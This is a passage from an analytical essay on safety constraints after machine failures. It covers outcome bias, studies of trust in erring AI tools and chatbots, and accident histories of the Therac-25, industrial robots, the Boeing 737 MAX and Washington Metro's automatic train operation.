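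### Judging a decision by its outcome

Jonathan Baron and John Hershey (1988) asked students to rate the quality of other people's decisions. In one case, a surgeon operates on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and lengthen his life, but 8% of patients die from it. Students rated the decision better when the man survived than when he died, though the surgeon knew the same things in both versions. Baron and Hershey called this outcome bias. It differs from hindsight bias, in which people who know what happened think they could have predicted it. Aiyer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with several hundred online participants and found the bias again.

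Outcomes are sometimes good evidence about risk. A regulator rarely knows the risk of a new machine precisely, so an accident is a reason to raise the estimate. Baron and Hershey's students, by contrast, knew the risk was 8%, so one death gave them no reason to revise it. People show outcome bias when they condemn a regulator's earlier approval as careless merely because an accident happened. After a few years without accidents, the same bias can contribute to the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to accept unsafe practices because nothing has gone wrong.

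In one experiment that Irlenbusch describes, participants judged someone more leniently for a bad result if that person had delegated the task to a machine, but not if they had delegated it to another person. A manager who expects such leniency has less reason to abandon a faulty system.

### Whether the older effects hold

Recent reviews find only a mild average dislike of AI. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found that responses to AI were, on average, 0.21 standard deviations less favourable than responses to humans. If responses follow a bell curve, a random person's response to a human would be more favourable than another's response to AI about 56% of the time. They conclude that the dislike depends strongly on context, is changing quickly and is often an artefact of how researchers study it.

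Another review, *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), proposes that people prefer AI when they think it more capable than humans and see no need for personal treatment. MIT Sloan gives forecasting a product's sales as an example, and counts more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants as evidence. But a general preference for humans or machines differs from a reaction to an error, and an average across studies provides little evidence about that reaction.

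In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool that drew ten diagrams and got one, three or five of them wrong. Participants could then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Errors on easy diagrams did not reduce bids significantly more than errors on hard ones.

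Bids fell by only 22%, while the tool's success rate fell by 44%, from nine in ten to five in ten. Someone who expected to do as well as the demonstration and cared only about average winnings would have bid 45 cents after one error and 25 after five. By this standard, people bid too little after one error and close to the right amount after five. But they had to write their own instructions for the tool, so they may reasonably have expected to do worse than the demonstration.

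In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss science, logic and probability questions with a chatbot. Each group's chatbot had argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable chatbot 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the chatbot that was always wrong persuaded participants 48% of the time, and the one that was always right did so 38% of the time.

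In a further experiment with feedback, participants followed chatbots more often than human advisers (83% vs. 65%), which is evidence against a general aversion to machines. But having a perfect record rather than a mixed one helped chatbots more than it helped people, so errors may still count more against a chatbot than against a person. Trust in the chatbots started high and fell with evidence of mistakes, much as in 2015.

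Outside the laboratory, many users keep trusting a machine after it errs. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a survey about false statements that chatbots present as fact, 49% of respondents reported no change in trust, 20% a minor drop and 31% a significant loss. One respondent had become more suspicious but used ChatGPT as much as before.

The older finding that visible errors reduce reliance has held up, but the claim that people generally prefer humans to machines, which the 2015 experiments did not show, has not. It is less certain whether people punish a machine more than a human for the same mistake. Irlenbusch also describes forecasting experiments in which people became less averse to the algorithm as experience and feedback taught them how it compared with them, so the 2015 result may partly reflect that its participants had little practice.

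### From individuals to institutions

The forecasting experiments may not show how regulators respond to an accident. Participants could lose at most a ten-dollar bonus. Each chose alone, for a few rounds, and the choice applied to nobody else. A regulator has engineers' reports and months of debate to consider, and the resulting rule may govern thousands of machines for decades. Deliberation could correct an individual's mistake, or it could lead a committee to adopt the restriction its most frightened member wants.

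Expertise doesn't reliably prevent algorithm aversion. Logg and colleagues found that national security professionals gave algorithmic advice less weight than laypeople did, which made their forecasts less accurate. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) defined aversion as rejecting correct algorithmic advice and found nearly the same rate at the US Military Academy at West Point (44.4%) as among the general public (45.1%). Both results, however, come from individuals answering questions in a study.

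Responsibility may matter more than expertise. Irlenbusch describes research in which experienced workers resisted an algorithm because they felt accountable for the consequences of accepting bad advice. A small cash bonus in an experiment does little to reproduce that fear of blame, which officials also feel.

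## Accident investigations of a radiotherapy machine, factory robots and the Boeing 737 MAX

Engineers and investigators learned enough about what went wrong with a radiotherapy machine, factory robots and the Boeing 737 MAX to compare each constraint with the fault it was meant to control. The radiotherapy machine's maker at first confidently blamed the wrong cause.

### The Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) made the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine, and installed eleven in Canada and the United States. Between June 1985 and January 1987, these machines gave six patients massive overdoses. The software safety researcher Nancy Leveson writes in *Medical Devices* that there was never an official investigation. The fullest account, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), is based on lawsuits and regulators' files.

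The machine could treat patients with either electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam at a target, and a filter then evened out the X-rays. This beam was about 100 times stronger than the one used for electron treatment. A turntable rotated the right equipment into the beam's path. If the strong beam came on while the turntable was in the wrong position, the patient could receive 100 times the intended dose.

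An earlier model, the Therac-20, guarded against this with independent circuits and mechanical interlocks, which physically prevent a machine from entering a dangerous state. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software checks instead. AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors and put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the figure.

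In July 1985, a Therac-25 in Hamilton, Ontario, shut down five seconds into a treatment and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed the key to proceed, and did so again each time the machine paused, until it locked after the fifth pause. Operators normally did this because the machines so often stopped for harmless reasons. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. The Hamilton patient had received an estimated 13,000 to 17,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical single dose.

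AECL could not reproduce the fault, but it suspected a switch that indicated the turntable's position. It redesigned the switch system and told hospitals that the change had improved safety by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000. About three months later, a machine with the new switch system overdosed a patient in Yakima, Washington. The machines had previously caused two known overdoses in roughly two and a half years of use, so the claimed improvement implied that the next would be more than 100,000 years away.

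The Yakima hospital could not explain its patient's burns and X-rayed her heating pad to see whether the wires matched the marks. The misdirected repair had left the danger in place, but the hospital's physicist later wrote that, after such an improvement in safety, the staff had not believed the machine could be at fault.

In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray, noticed the mistake, moved the cursor up and changed it to "e" for electron. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software checked for changes only at the start of that period. She finished editing within that time, so the turntable moved to the electron position while the beam kept its X-ray settings. The radiation overwhelmed the sensors, so the screen showed a dose that was too low, along with the message "Malfunction 54". She pressed the key to proceed, and the machine fired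 again.

AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day, could not reproduce the malfunction and reportedly said that an overdose was impossible. The hospital resumed treatments on 7 April. Four days later, the same operator made the same correction for another patient, with the same result. Both men died of their injuries. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator until they could produce the error at will, and found that it depended on how fast she typed.

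In a letter, AECL told hospitals to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape its switch open. This blocked the known way of triggering one fault. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the hazard, and demanded a full corrective plan. While AECL and the FDA argued over drafts of the plan, hospitals kept using the machines.

The next overdose, in Yakima in January 1987, had a different cause. The software checked the turntable only when a counter was not zero. The counter could go no higher than 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass and the software skipped the check. An operator happened to press the "set" button at that moment. The patient should have received 86 rads and may have received 8,000 to 10,000.

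In February, the FDA and the Canadian authorities had AECL recommend that hospitals stop using the machines for routine treatment until the company had a complete, approved plan. The halt lasted until August. The final plan corrected the known software errors and added a hardware circuit that would shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, whatever the software did. Other additions included an independent turntable sensor and interlocks.

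| Response | Effect on the Tyler fault | Effect on the 1987 Yakima fault |
|---|---|---|
| Redesigned turntable switches (1985) | None | None |
| Disabled editing key (1986) | Blocks it if operators comply | None |
| Correcting the Tyler software error | Removes it | None |
| Locking the machine after a dose malfunction | Prevents repeat doses | Prevents repeat doses |
| Hardware shutdown after one excessive pulse (1987) | Cuts off the overdose | Cuts off the overdose |

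The Therac-20 provides unusually good evidence that hardware protection works, because it contained the same software error that killed two people in Tyler, Texas. At the University of Chicago, a physicist noticed that his Therac-20 blew fuses whenever a new class of students began to use it. The students were triggering the error by editing prescriptions in unusual ways, but the machine's protective circuits kept the beam from turning on.

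The 1987 halt and the hardware changes therefore addressed the mechanism behind the overdoses, and the approved plan specified the condition for ending the halt. AECL's earlier responses are harder to judge. It was reasonable to suspect a switch, but not to claim a 100,000-fold improvement while telling the FDA that it could not be sure of the cause. In November 1985, before four of the six overdoses, Canadian regulators had also asked for an independent check on the turntable and for the machine to lock after a dose malfunction. AECL made neither change and instead reduced the number of times an operator could press "proceed" from five to three.

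The Canadian proposals might not have prevented all four. At Tyler, the turntable was in the position indicated on the screen but the beam was wrong, so a check on position alone could have missed the problem. But locking the machine would have spared the first Tyler patient a second dose. The regulators did not know about either software error, but they had recognized that only software protected the patient from the beam. This general diagnosis proved more useful than AECL's precise but mistaken one.

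The successor was the same machine with the older kind of protection, hardware interlocks, restored. Other manufacturers may not have learned from it. In *The Therac-25*, a review written thirty years later, Leveson (2017) wrote that engineers still often replace hardware interlocks with software, that radiation overdoses continue, and that the FDA's follow-through was weak after an impressive start. She draws on long experience of accident investigations but gives no count, so it is hard to tell how often engineers replace interlocks this way.

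### Factory robots

In January 1979, Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at a Ford casting plant in Michigan, climbed into a storage rack served by robotic vehicles, and one of them struck and killed him. He is the first person known to have died in a robot accident. Judge Sullivan of the Michigan appeals court wrote that Williams had gone in to investigate a malfunction, while the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th* says he was fetching a part because the robot was too slow. His family claimed the machine had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise, and a jury awarded them $10 million.

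Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Kawasaki plant in Japan, died in July 1981 when a robot pinned him against another machine. Opening the barrier around the robot would have cut its power, but he had jumped over the barrier to check a fault and apparently started the robot by accident. His colleagues did not know how to stop it. The plant removed that robot and put fences as tall as a person around its other two robots.

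The third case has the most detailed public account. In July 1984, a die-casting worker in Michigan got past a safety rail while a robot was running, and its back end pinned him against a steel safety pole installed to limit the arm's movement. According to *Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot*, published by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, he had no crush injuries. The robot stalled and kept pressing on his chest until his heart and breathing stopped.

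His employer replaced the rail with a chain-link fence. In the CDC's *Fatal Accident Summary Report*, federal investigators recommended the same for other factories, with gates that interlock with the robot, and warned about free-standing poles. They also recommended extensive training and thought the victim's behaviour might have been the main cause. The International Labour Organization also blamed most robot accidents on human error but asked designers to build in protection, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Robots May Imperil Safety, Group Warns*. More training seems a weak remedy for this death. The man had finished a week-long robot course, including safety, about a month earlier, and his colleagues had warned him not to go in.

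Fencing became the standard safeguard in the 1980s, and it suited the robots of the time. The Michigan robot repeated a programme of 27 steps about once a minute and could not tell a casting from a person, so the factory had to keep people away from it. A tall fence with an interlocked gate also protects people better than a rail, because the easiest way in is through the gate, and opening it turns off the robot.

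But a fence does little to protect someone who has to work inside it. The CDC cites surveys in which unauthorised entry accounted for 11.2% of robot injuries in Japan and 5.1% in Sweden. The largest share in both countries happened while people were programming or repairing robots. This may be partly because barriers were already preventing injuries from unauthorised entry. Still, *Proposal of Revision of Regulations Based on Labour Accident Analysis* (Hoshi, Ikeda and colleagues, 2012), a later Japanese study, found that accidents were most often due to people entering a robot's working area for maintenance and inspection. Those workers need a way to cut the power and keep it off, or a robot that moves slowly while they are close.

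Engineers eventually built robots that could work without a fence. In 2016, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for how people could share a workspace with them. One method, speed-and-separation monitoring, uses sensors to measure the distance between person and robot, and slows or stops the robot before they touch.

Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres a second towards a robot arm moving at 1 metre a second. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.4 seconds to stop the arm. In that half-second, the person covers 0.8 metres and the arm about 0.3, so the system must begin to react when they are at least 1.1 metres apart, plus a margin for measurement error. If the arm moves at a quarter of that speed and brakes equally hard, the distance falls to about 0.36 metres. The robot can therefore keep working near people if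 it moves slowly.

Another method, power and force limiting, allows contact but restricts how hard the robot can press. The specification sets limits for different parts of the body, based on the pressure that causes pain. A robot that released its pressure on contact would probably not have killed the man in the 1984 Michigan accident.

These features don't make every use of such a robot safe. Omron's *Collaborative Robots*, a manufacturer's guide, lists force sensing, rounded edges and collision detection among the typical features, but adds that a factory still has to assess the hazards of the particular job. An arm that limits its force is still dangerous if it is holding a knife. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, likewise treats collaboration as a property of the whole application rather than of the robot. It also incorporates the 2016 guidance,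 sets more explicit requirements for safety functions, sorts robots into classes and covers cybersecurity where it affects safety.

Japan's rule requiring fences around industrial robots changed more slowly than the technology. The country added a section on industrial robots to its safety ordinance in 1983. Thirty years later, Kawasaki Robotics complained in its *e-News* (2013) that any robot with an output above 80 watts still had to have a fence, even though ISO standards allowed people and robots to work together. The rule applied regardless of whether the robot could detect a person. The labour ministry amended the rules that December, after a study that included a survey of manufacturers and users. According to *Global harmonization of safety*, the survey found potential demand for shared work between people and robots, but also problems with how companies assessed its risks.

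One successor was a robot from Japan's FANUC that can lift 35 kilograms and, according to TÜV Rheinland's *A collaborative robot closer to humans safer to work with*, needs no safety fence. The fence was reasonable in 1983 and still is for many fast, heavy robots. It became excessive for robots that could limit their own force, but the rule had no provision for exempting them automatically. The ISO standard adapted sooner. Plant Services' *Collaborative operation of robots and humans comes to the forefront* traces its 2011 edition to a 1999 US standard that was voluntary, though government inspectors would consult it. Experts can revise a voluntary standard without persuading a ministry to change the law.

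### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had equipped the MAX with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the aircraft seemed to be approaching a stall. Two vanes on the nose measured the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time. In both crashes one vane supplied false readings, as Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) acknowledges. MCAS pushed the nose down, the pilots pulled it up, and MCAS pushed it down again.

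The same false readings set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column loudly to warn of a stall. Aviation Week's *New Federal Law Mandates Safety System Upgrades For 737 MAX* names the poor design of MCAS and Boeing's decision not to tell pilots about the system as the main contributors to the crashes. It also says that false data and needless alerts helped confuse the crews.

After the first crash, the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots a procedure for dealing with unwanted nose-down commands, but the software stayed the same. Like AECL's disabled key, this relied on the operator to avoid a fault that the manufacturer had not removed. The procedure could work, since pilots could switch off the motor that moved the tail, but they had to recognise the problem within seconds, at low altitude, among several other warnings. The second crash came four months after the order.

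Regulators then grounded the type for about 20 months. The FAA also stopped letting Boeing issue the final airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft, a power it has since restored. The FAA's proposal for ending the grounding, *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), required new flight-control and display software, revised crew procedures, different wiring for the tail controls and a test of the sensors. The new MCAS compares both vanes and does nothing if their readings differ by too much. It can activate only once each time the aircraft reaches a high angle, and it can't move the tail farther than pilots can counter with the control column. Pilots also had to train in a simulator before flying the MAX again.

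Each change to MCAS addresses a different part of the failure. Comparing the vanes protects against a single faulty sensor. If the comparison fails, the limit on activations prevents repeated nose-down pushes, and the limit on authority leaves the pilots able to recover. The grounding was broad but reasonable after two similar crashes in a small, new fleet, and it could end once regulators approved the redesign.

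A disagreement between two vanes shows that one of them is wrong but not which one. European regulators therefore wanted a third source of data, and Boeing developed one in software for the MAX 10, the longest version of the aircraft. Five monitors compare each vane's behaviour with the behaviour expected at that stage of flight. For example, a working vane briefly swings to a high value as the aircraft lifts off. If a vane fails a check, the system blocks its data or substitutes a default value, and an "AOA FAIL" message shows the pilots which side has failed.

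Boeing's engineers searched several million flight records for past failures of these sensors and concluded that the monitors would have caught every one. That is much better evidence than AECL had for its switch, though it covers only the kinds of failure that have already happened. Boeing also added a switch that silences the stick shaker in case a bad reading gets past the monitors. Canada had required such a switch, and in the meantime Canadian and European regulators allowed pilots to pull a circuit breaker to stop the shaker from distracting them. The FAA opposed this because reaching for the breaker could also distract a pilot from flying.

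### The crew-alerting rule and its exemption

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. One provision barred the FAA from certifying any new airliner design after 27 December 2022 unless it had a modern crew-alerting system, which gives pilots specific cues and guidance about a failure instead of only lights and sounds. The 737 did not have one. Its basic design predated the alerting rules, and the FAA had exempted the MAX from parts of them after Boeing argued that the design was safe and that compliance would add needless cost and training.

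Two years seemed long enough to certify the MAX 7 and MAX 10, the smallest and largest versions, so few people expected the deadline to affect them. But the FAA was now examining Boeing's work much more closely, partly because the same law required it to, and neither aircraft was ready as the deadline approached.

Congress exempted the MAX 7 and MAX 10 from the alerting requirement in December 2022, with conditions that the FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) describes. Starting one year after the MAX 10 is certified, every newly built MAX must have the improved angle-of-attack system and a means of silencing false stall and overspeed warnings. Three years after that certification, no MAX may fly without them. Boeing must pay for the work. The alerting requirement still applies to designs submitted for certification on or after 27 December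 2020, so it will cover Boeing's next new airliner.

Boeing argued that pilots move between versions of the 737, and that giving two of them a different set of warnings could cause the confusion Congress wanted to prevent. The deadline would also have left the MAX 8s and 9s already in service unchanged, although both aircraft that crashed were MAX 8s. The retrofit, which Air Freight News' *US FAA to review Boeing cockpit alerting system for MAX 10* describes as a condition of the waiver, covers all the MAX 8s and 9s in service.

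Relatives of people who died in the crashes and the union for American Airlines' pilots opposed the exemption. Investigators had cited confusion among multiple alerts as a likely contributor to both accidents. A modern alerting system would help with many kinds of failure, while the retrofit deals mainly with one kind of sensor and two kinds of noise. Opponents could also point out that the MAX had already received one exemption from alerting rules on the grounds that it was safe enough. Granting another after two crashes looks rather like the normalisation of deviance, and it gives manufacturers reason to expect Congress to move deadlines they miss.

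The exemption was probably justified because its conditions address the sensor failure that investigators found and apply to the whole fleet, not only the two newest versions. The case for it would be weaker if the next serious failure on a MAX involved another system and the crew couldn't make sense of the warnings. Nobody has a good estimate of how likely this is.

The timetable is harder to defend because Congress tied the deadlines to the MAX 10's certification, so every delay to that aircraft also delayed the repair of the others. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA certified the MAX 10 on 20 October 2026. New aircraft must therefore comply by October 2027 and existing ones by October 2029, eleven years after the first crash. A fixed final date would have given Boeing a reason to finish the sensor system separately if the MAX 10 ran late. Norris reported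 in *Boeing Requests 737-7/10 Exemption To Avoid Safety Upgrade Delay* that Boeing asked for a temporary exemption from new requirements for a different stall-related system to avoid delaying the sensor upgrade.

The alerting rule caused little of the long delay in certifying the two aircraft. Congress had removed that obstacle by the end of 2022, but the FAA (2026) did not certify the MAX 7 until 3 August 2026. One reason was the engine anti-ice system, which could overheat the engine inlet and weaken the structure around it. Boeing's *Certification progress reported on 737 MAX models, 777-9* (2026) still listed the fix among the last items that July. The certified MAX 7 has the new anti-ice system and updated flight-control software and crew alerting. The MAX 10 is the first airliner that the FAA has certified under the full requirements of the 2020 law, and Boeing had 1,555 orders for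 it when it was approved.

### Costs outside the investigation

Accident investigations cover the people a machine hurt but rarely those who went without it afterwards, so they leave out much of the harm caused by constraints on the machine.

The harm and benefit of the Therac-25 halt can be roughly estimated. The Tyler clinic had treated more than 500 patients in two years on its machine. If the other ten machines were as busy, a six-month halt affected about 1,400 patients, who had to wait, go elsewhere or accept another treatment. Six overdoses in about 20 months suggest that the halt prevented roughly two more. On those figures, the halt did more harm than good if more than one in 700 of the affected patients suffered comparable harm from the disruption.

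The true break-even point was probably lower, because AECL had already warned hospitals about both known faults, making another overdose less likely. But the FDA let hospitals treat individual patients whose need outweighed the risk, so many of the people most endangered by delay would still have been treated. Leveson and Turner say there is no simple answer to when a device that also saves lives should be forbidden, and that science and engineering alone can't settle the question. A record of what happened to those 1,400 patients would at least have shown the tradeoff the FDA faced.

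## Before-and-after records from Washington's Metro and stock exchanges

The drawbacks of a constraint are easier to measure on railways and stock exchanges, which record almost everything they do. Washington's Metro stopped letting computers drive its trains after a fatal crash in 2009 and began allowing it again in 2024. US exchanges introduced trading halts for individual shares after prices collapsed for a few minutes in 2010, and China tried a market-wide halt in 2016. Each case has figures from periods with and without the constraint, although other things often changed at the same time.

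### How a stopped train went undetected

On 22 June 2009, a Metro train running in automatic mode hit the back of a stationary train near Fort Totten station in Washington. Nine people died, including the driver of the moving train. Metro then put every train under manual control.

Metro's control system has three parts. *Train protection* detects where trains are and gives each one a maximum speed that should keep it clear of the train ahead. *Automatic driving* accelerates and brakes the train and stops it at the platform. *Supervision* manages routes and the timetable, and can slow trains. The *Rail Automation Program Update* from the Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority (WMATA), which runs Metro, classes only train protection as fail-safe, meaning that a breakdown should stop trains rather than endanger them. WMATA's *Rail Operations and Safety Update* (2024) shows that train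 protection works the same way whether a person or a computer is driving.

The system detects trains by sending electrical signals through the rails. Each section of track has a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other. When the section is empty, the signal reaches the receiver. When a train is there, its wheels divert the signal, and the system treats the section as occupied because the signal is missing.

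In *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), the National Transportation Safety Board traced the crash to a false signal. The transmitter's circuits produced an unwanted oscillation, which travelled through the equipment racks to the receiver and mimicked the real signal. The section of track therefore appeared empty while a train stood on it. Five days before the crash, technicians had fitted a new part and raised the transmitter's power from 30% to 55%. The new setting was within specification, but it made the false signal strong enough to register.

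For those five days, the section failed to detect almost every train that crossed it. An undetected train receives no speed command and has to stop, but fast trains had enough momentum to reach the next section, where the system could detect them again. On 22 June, one train entered at about 25 miles an hour and stopped entirely inside the faulty section. The system then sent a 55-mile-an-hour speed command to the train behind. Its driver applied the emergency brake, but a curve and a fence had hidden the stopped train until it was too late to avoid a collision.

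### The case for manual driving

The driver of the struck train was operating it manually, against Metro's rules, because he doubted that the automatic system would stop properly at stations. The NTSB concluded that the faulty section would have failed to detect the train in either mode. But manual driving affected where the train stopped. The driver could have gone at 45 miles an hour but had slowed for traffic ahead, and at that lower speed his train could not roll clear of the section. A computer-driven train could have arrived just as slowly in heavy traffic, so where the train stopped was mostly bad luck.

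Turning off automatic driving was a misdirected constraint because it did not repair the part that failed, but there was a decent case for it as an interim step. A person driving the second train might have stayed well below 55 miles an hour, as the driver ahead had done, and had time to stop. The NTSB also cited research showing that people who supervise reliable automation often fail to notice when it goes wrong.

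Metro also had good reason to distrust its train detection elsewhere. Tests after the crash found the oscillation in the transmitters of 208 track circuits. In August 2010, the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2010) called the remaining oscillation an unacceptable risk and urged Metro to remove every circuit module of that generation. Manual driving had a drawback even then, since slower trains are more likely to stop inside a faulty section. But it was reasonable to want a person choosing the speed until Metro had replaced the suspect modules.

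Metro had undercorrected four years earlier. In 2005, two near-collisions close to Rosslyn station exposed the same kind of detection failure. Engineers responded with a better test, in which technicians simulate a train in the middle of a section as well as near the end, but Metro failed to make sure that technicians used it. None of the technicians the NTSB interviewed after Fort Totten knew about the test, and the board concluded that it would have revealed the fault before the crash.

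### Fifteen years of manual driving

By August 2016, Metro had replaced enough track circuits to resume automatic driving on the Red Line, where the crash had happened, for eight-car trains at rush hour. The Federal Transit Administration's *Stop Signal Overrun Investigation* (2016) says other lines might follow in 2017 and 2018. The partial return ended, however, and automatic driving did not resume on the Red Line until 15 December 2024. It reached the whole system on 15 June 2025.

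The strongest reason for the interim limit had therefore stopped applying to the Red Line at least eight years before the limit ended there. Metro's chief executive, Randy Clarke, acknowledged in ABC News' *Some US transit systems weigh whether to run trains without a human* (2026) that the crash had "paralyzed" plans for further automation for many years, though he said the automatic driving system had nothing to do with the crash.

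After the crash, Metro made every train stop at the platform mark for eight-car trains, whereas the automatic system would have stopped a six-car train at a different mark. The federal investigators described the return to automatic driving only in terms of eight-car trains, so the stopping rule may have made it harder to lift the manual driving requirement, which Metro also adopted after the crash.

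Manual driving also carried a safety risk. In some manual settings, a train can pass a red signal at just under 15 miles an hour without the brakes coming on automatically. The FTA counted 68 overruns of stop signals between January 2012 and July 2016. None led to a collision between trains, but in three cases a train or maintenance vehicle came within seconds of hitting a passenger train or workers on the track.

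Most of these overruns probably had little to do with the lack of automatic driving. *Red Signal Overruns* (2025), a report by the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission, which oversees Metro's safety, reviewed 42 overruns from January 2021 to April 2025. Twenty-three happened in rail yards or involved maintenance vehicles, where automatic driving isn't available. Another 13 happened in conditions that require manual driving anyway, such as trains sharing a single track. Automatic driving could have prevented only the other 6, or about 1.4 a year. At that rate, fifteen years of manual driving would have allowed about 20 extra overruns.

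Metro estimated in 2025 that automatic driving at the system's full design speeds would save about $7 million a year. If the savings would have been similar earlier, Metro missed out on about $56 million in the eight years after 2016, and passengers lost time as well. None of these losses would have been decisive in 2009, when another undetected train could have killed people, but they should have counted for much more once Metro had replaced the faulty circuits.

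### The first months of automatic driving

WMATA's *Automatic Train Operations Update* (2025) reports Metro's early results. Between 15 December 2024 and early April 2025, automatic trains on the Red Line had no red-signal overruns, compared with three on the manual lines. The end-to-end travel time on the Red Line fell from 70 to 66 minutes. Of 674,249 automatic stops, 99.97% were correct.

The remaining 0.03% caused a dispute. When a train overruns a station, going past the end of the platform, Metro's practice is to continue to the next station without letting passengers off.

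| Period | Automatic Red Line overruns | Per day | Manual overruns, whole system | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 December to 15 January | 84 | 2.6 | 24 | 0.8 |
| 16 January to 15 February | 69 | 2.2 | 24 | 0.8 |
| 16 February to 15 March | 46 | 1.6 | 25 | 0.9 |
| 16 March to 5 April | 13 | 0.6 | 17 | 0.8 |

The daily rate on the Red Line fell by about three-quarters from the first period to the last, though the last period is only three weeks long.

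Automatic trains overran platforms more often than manually driven ones, despite a success rate of 99.97%. Metro's trains make about 1.15 million stops a month, so manual trains must have made roughly 3.6 million in those sixteen weeks. They overran the platform 90 times, or about once in 40,000 stops. Automatic trains overran about once in 3,200 stops, roughly twelve times as often. Even in the last three weeks, the automatic rate was about four times the manual one.

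The three red-signal overruns are much weaker evidence. Automatic trains made about 16% of Metro's stops in those months. If an overrun were equally likely at every stop, whether the train was automatic or manual, there would still be about a 60% chance that all three happened on manual trains.

The shorter trip is also hard to attribute, because the Red Line's speed limits rose at the same time. In September 2024, Metro had predicted that automatic driving would save 3.9 minutes and higher speeds would save 2.2. The four minutes saved could have come from either change or both.

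### The safety commission's objections

In April 2025, the commission refused to let automatic driving spread to other lines. According to WMSC's *Meeting Minutes for 4 8 2025* (2025), its staff worried that a train running past a platform could hit workers on the track or leave passengers unable to get out in an emergency. Metro was projecting about 360 automatic overruns a year, similar to the level in 1996, before federal investigators called for a full study of the problem. Nobody was sure why trains kept overrunning at Judiciary Square station.

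The minutes list 217 automatic overruns and 21 manual ones, while Metro's table lists 212 and 90. The commission's manual count may cover only the Red Line, but the minutes do not explain the difference.

Metro replied that the FTA did not require agencies to report station overruns, and that two other transit agencies with similar success rates did not treat them as safety events. But both agencies had platforms two cars longer than their trains. Metro's eight-car trains filled the whole platform, so a small stopping error that would be harmless at the other two agencies could leave a Metro train partly in the tunnel.

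As conditions for approval, the commission required Metro to adopt a formal process for reviewing overruns, schedule software updates for its newest cars and add protection for people working within 800 feet of the stopping mark. Metro also had to schedule the removal of a button that let drivers cancel a station stop, which some had been pressing by mistake. The constraint was temporary, with something close to a criterion for lifting it, and it addressed known causes of the problem.

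Metro had planned to start automatic service on the Green Line on 13 April, but started it on the Green and Yellow lines on 23 May, about six weeks late. Trains' *DC Metrorail still seeking cause of automated operation overruns* (2025) reported 25 overruns in the first ten days, ten fewer than when automatic service started on the Red Line. The delay had little downside, and Metro made some of the repairs because of it.

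### Results from 2026

Station overruns had been falling, but automatic driving on the Blue, Orange and Silver lines brought another increase, according to the commission's 2025 annual report (WMSC, 2026). By June 2026, Metro was averaging 7.5 station overruns a day, according to WMATA's *Safety and System Readiness Update* (2026). That is about 2,700 a year, compared with 144 in 2023, the commission's figure in WTOP's *A warning for Metro about expanding automated train service*. More careful counting may explain some of the increase, since overruns by manually driven trains were also running at about twice the 2023 rate in early 2025, but it is unlikely to account for all of a nineteenfold increase.

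The other results were good. No train overran a red signal in automatic mode in the first year of systemwide service. The average passenger's trip fell from 25 minutes to 23.5, and operating cost fell from $13.25 to $12.38 a mile. At the 2015 ridership of 730,000 passengers a weekday, saving each passenger a minute and a half would total about 18,000 hours a day.

However, red-signal overruns became more frequent across the whole system. WMSC's *Rail Vehicle Operators Entering Stop-and-Proceed Mode Inspection* (2026) counts 12 in 2025 and 11 in the first half of 2026, though WMSC's *Red Signal Overrun at Brentwood Rail Yard* (2026) gives 11 for 2025. The commission called the 2026 rate statistically higher, but even if the rate had been constant, 11 or more of the 23 overruns would fall in the last six of the eighteen months about one time in nine.

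Automatic driving has not solved the problem of trains passing red signals, and the commission's review had suggested it wouldn't. Drivers can still take a train past a red signal in the mode that allows slow movement without speed commands. In June 2026, an inspector checked seven occasions when drivers used that mode and found that on one of them the driver had not asked for permission. A device that stopped trains at red signals in every mode would address this, and Metro was already looking into one in 2016.

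The commission estimates that automatic driving prevents about 1.4 red-signal overruns a year on Metro. It also seems to add about 2,400 station overruns a year, so it makes Metro safer only if a red-signal overrun is at least 1,700 times as dangerous as a station overrun. That is possible, because a red-signal overrun can end in a collision between two full trains, while a station overrun usually ends in a missed stop. Nobody has published an estimate of the relative danger. With the savings in time and money included, the return to automatic driving was probably right, and fixing the stopping errors would make the case for it much stronger.

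Stopping accuracy will matter even more for the successor system. In April 2026, Metro's board backed a plan costing nearly $1 billion that could let Red Line trains run without a driver from 2033. The plan includes barriers to keep passengers off the tracks, and trains would presumably have to line up with the openings.

### Halting trades after the 2010 crash
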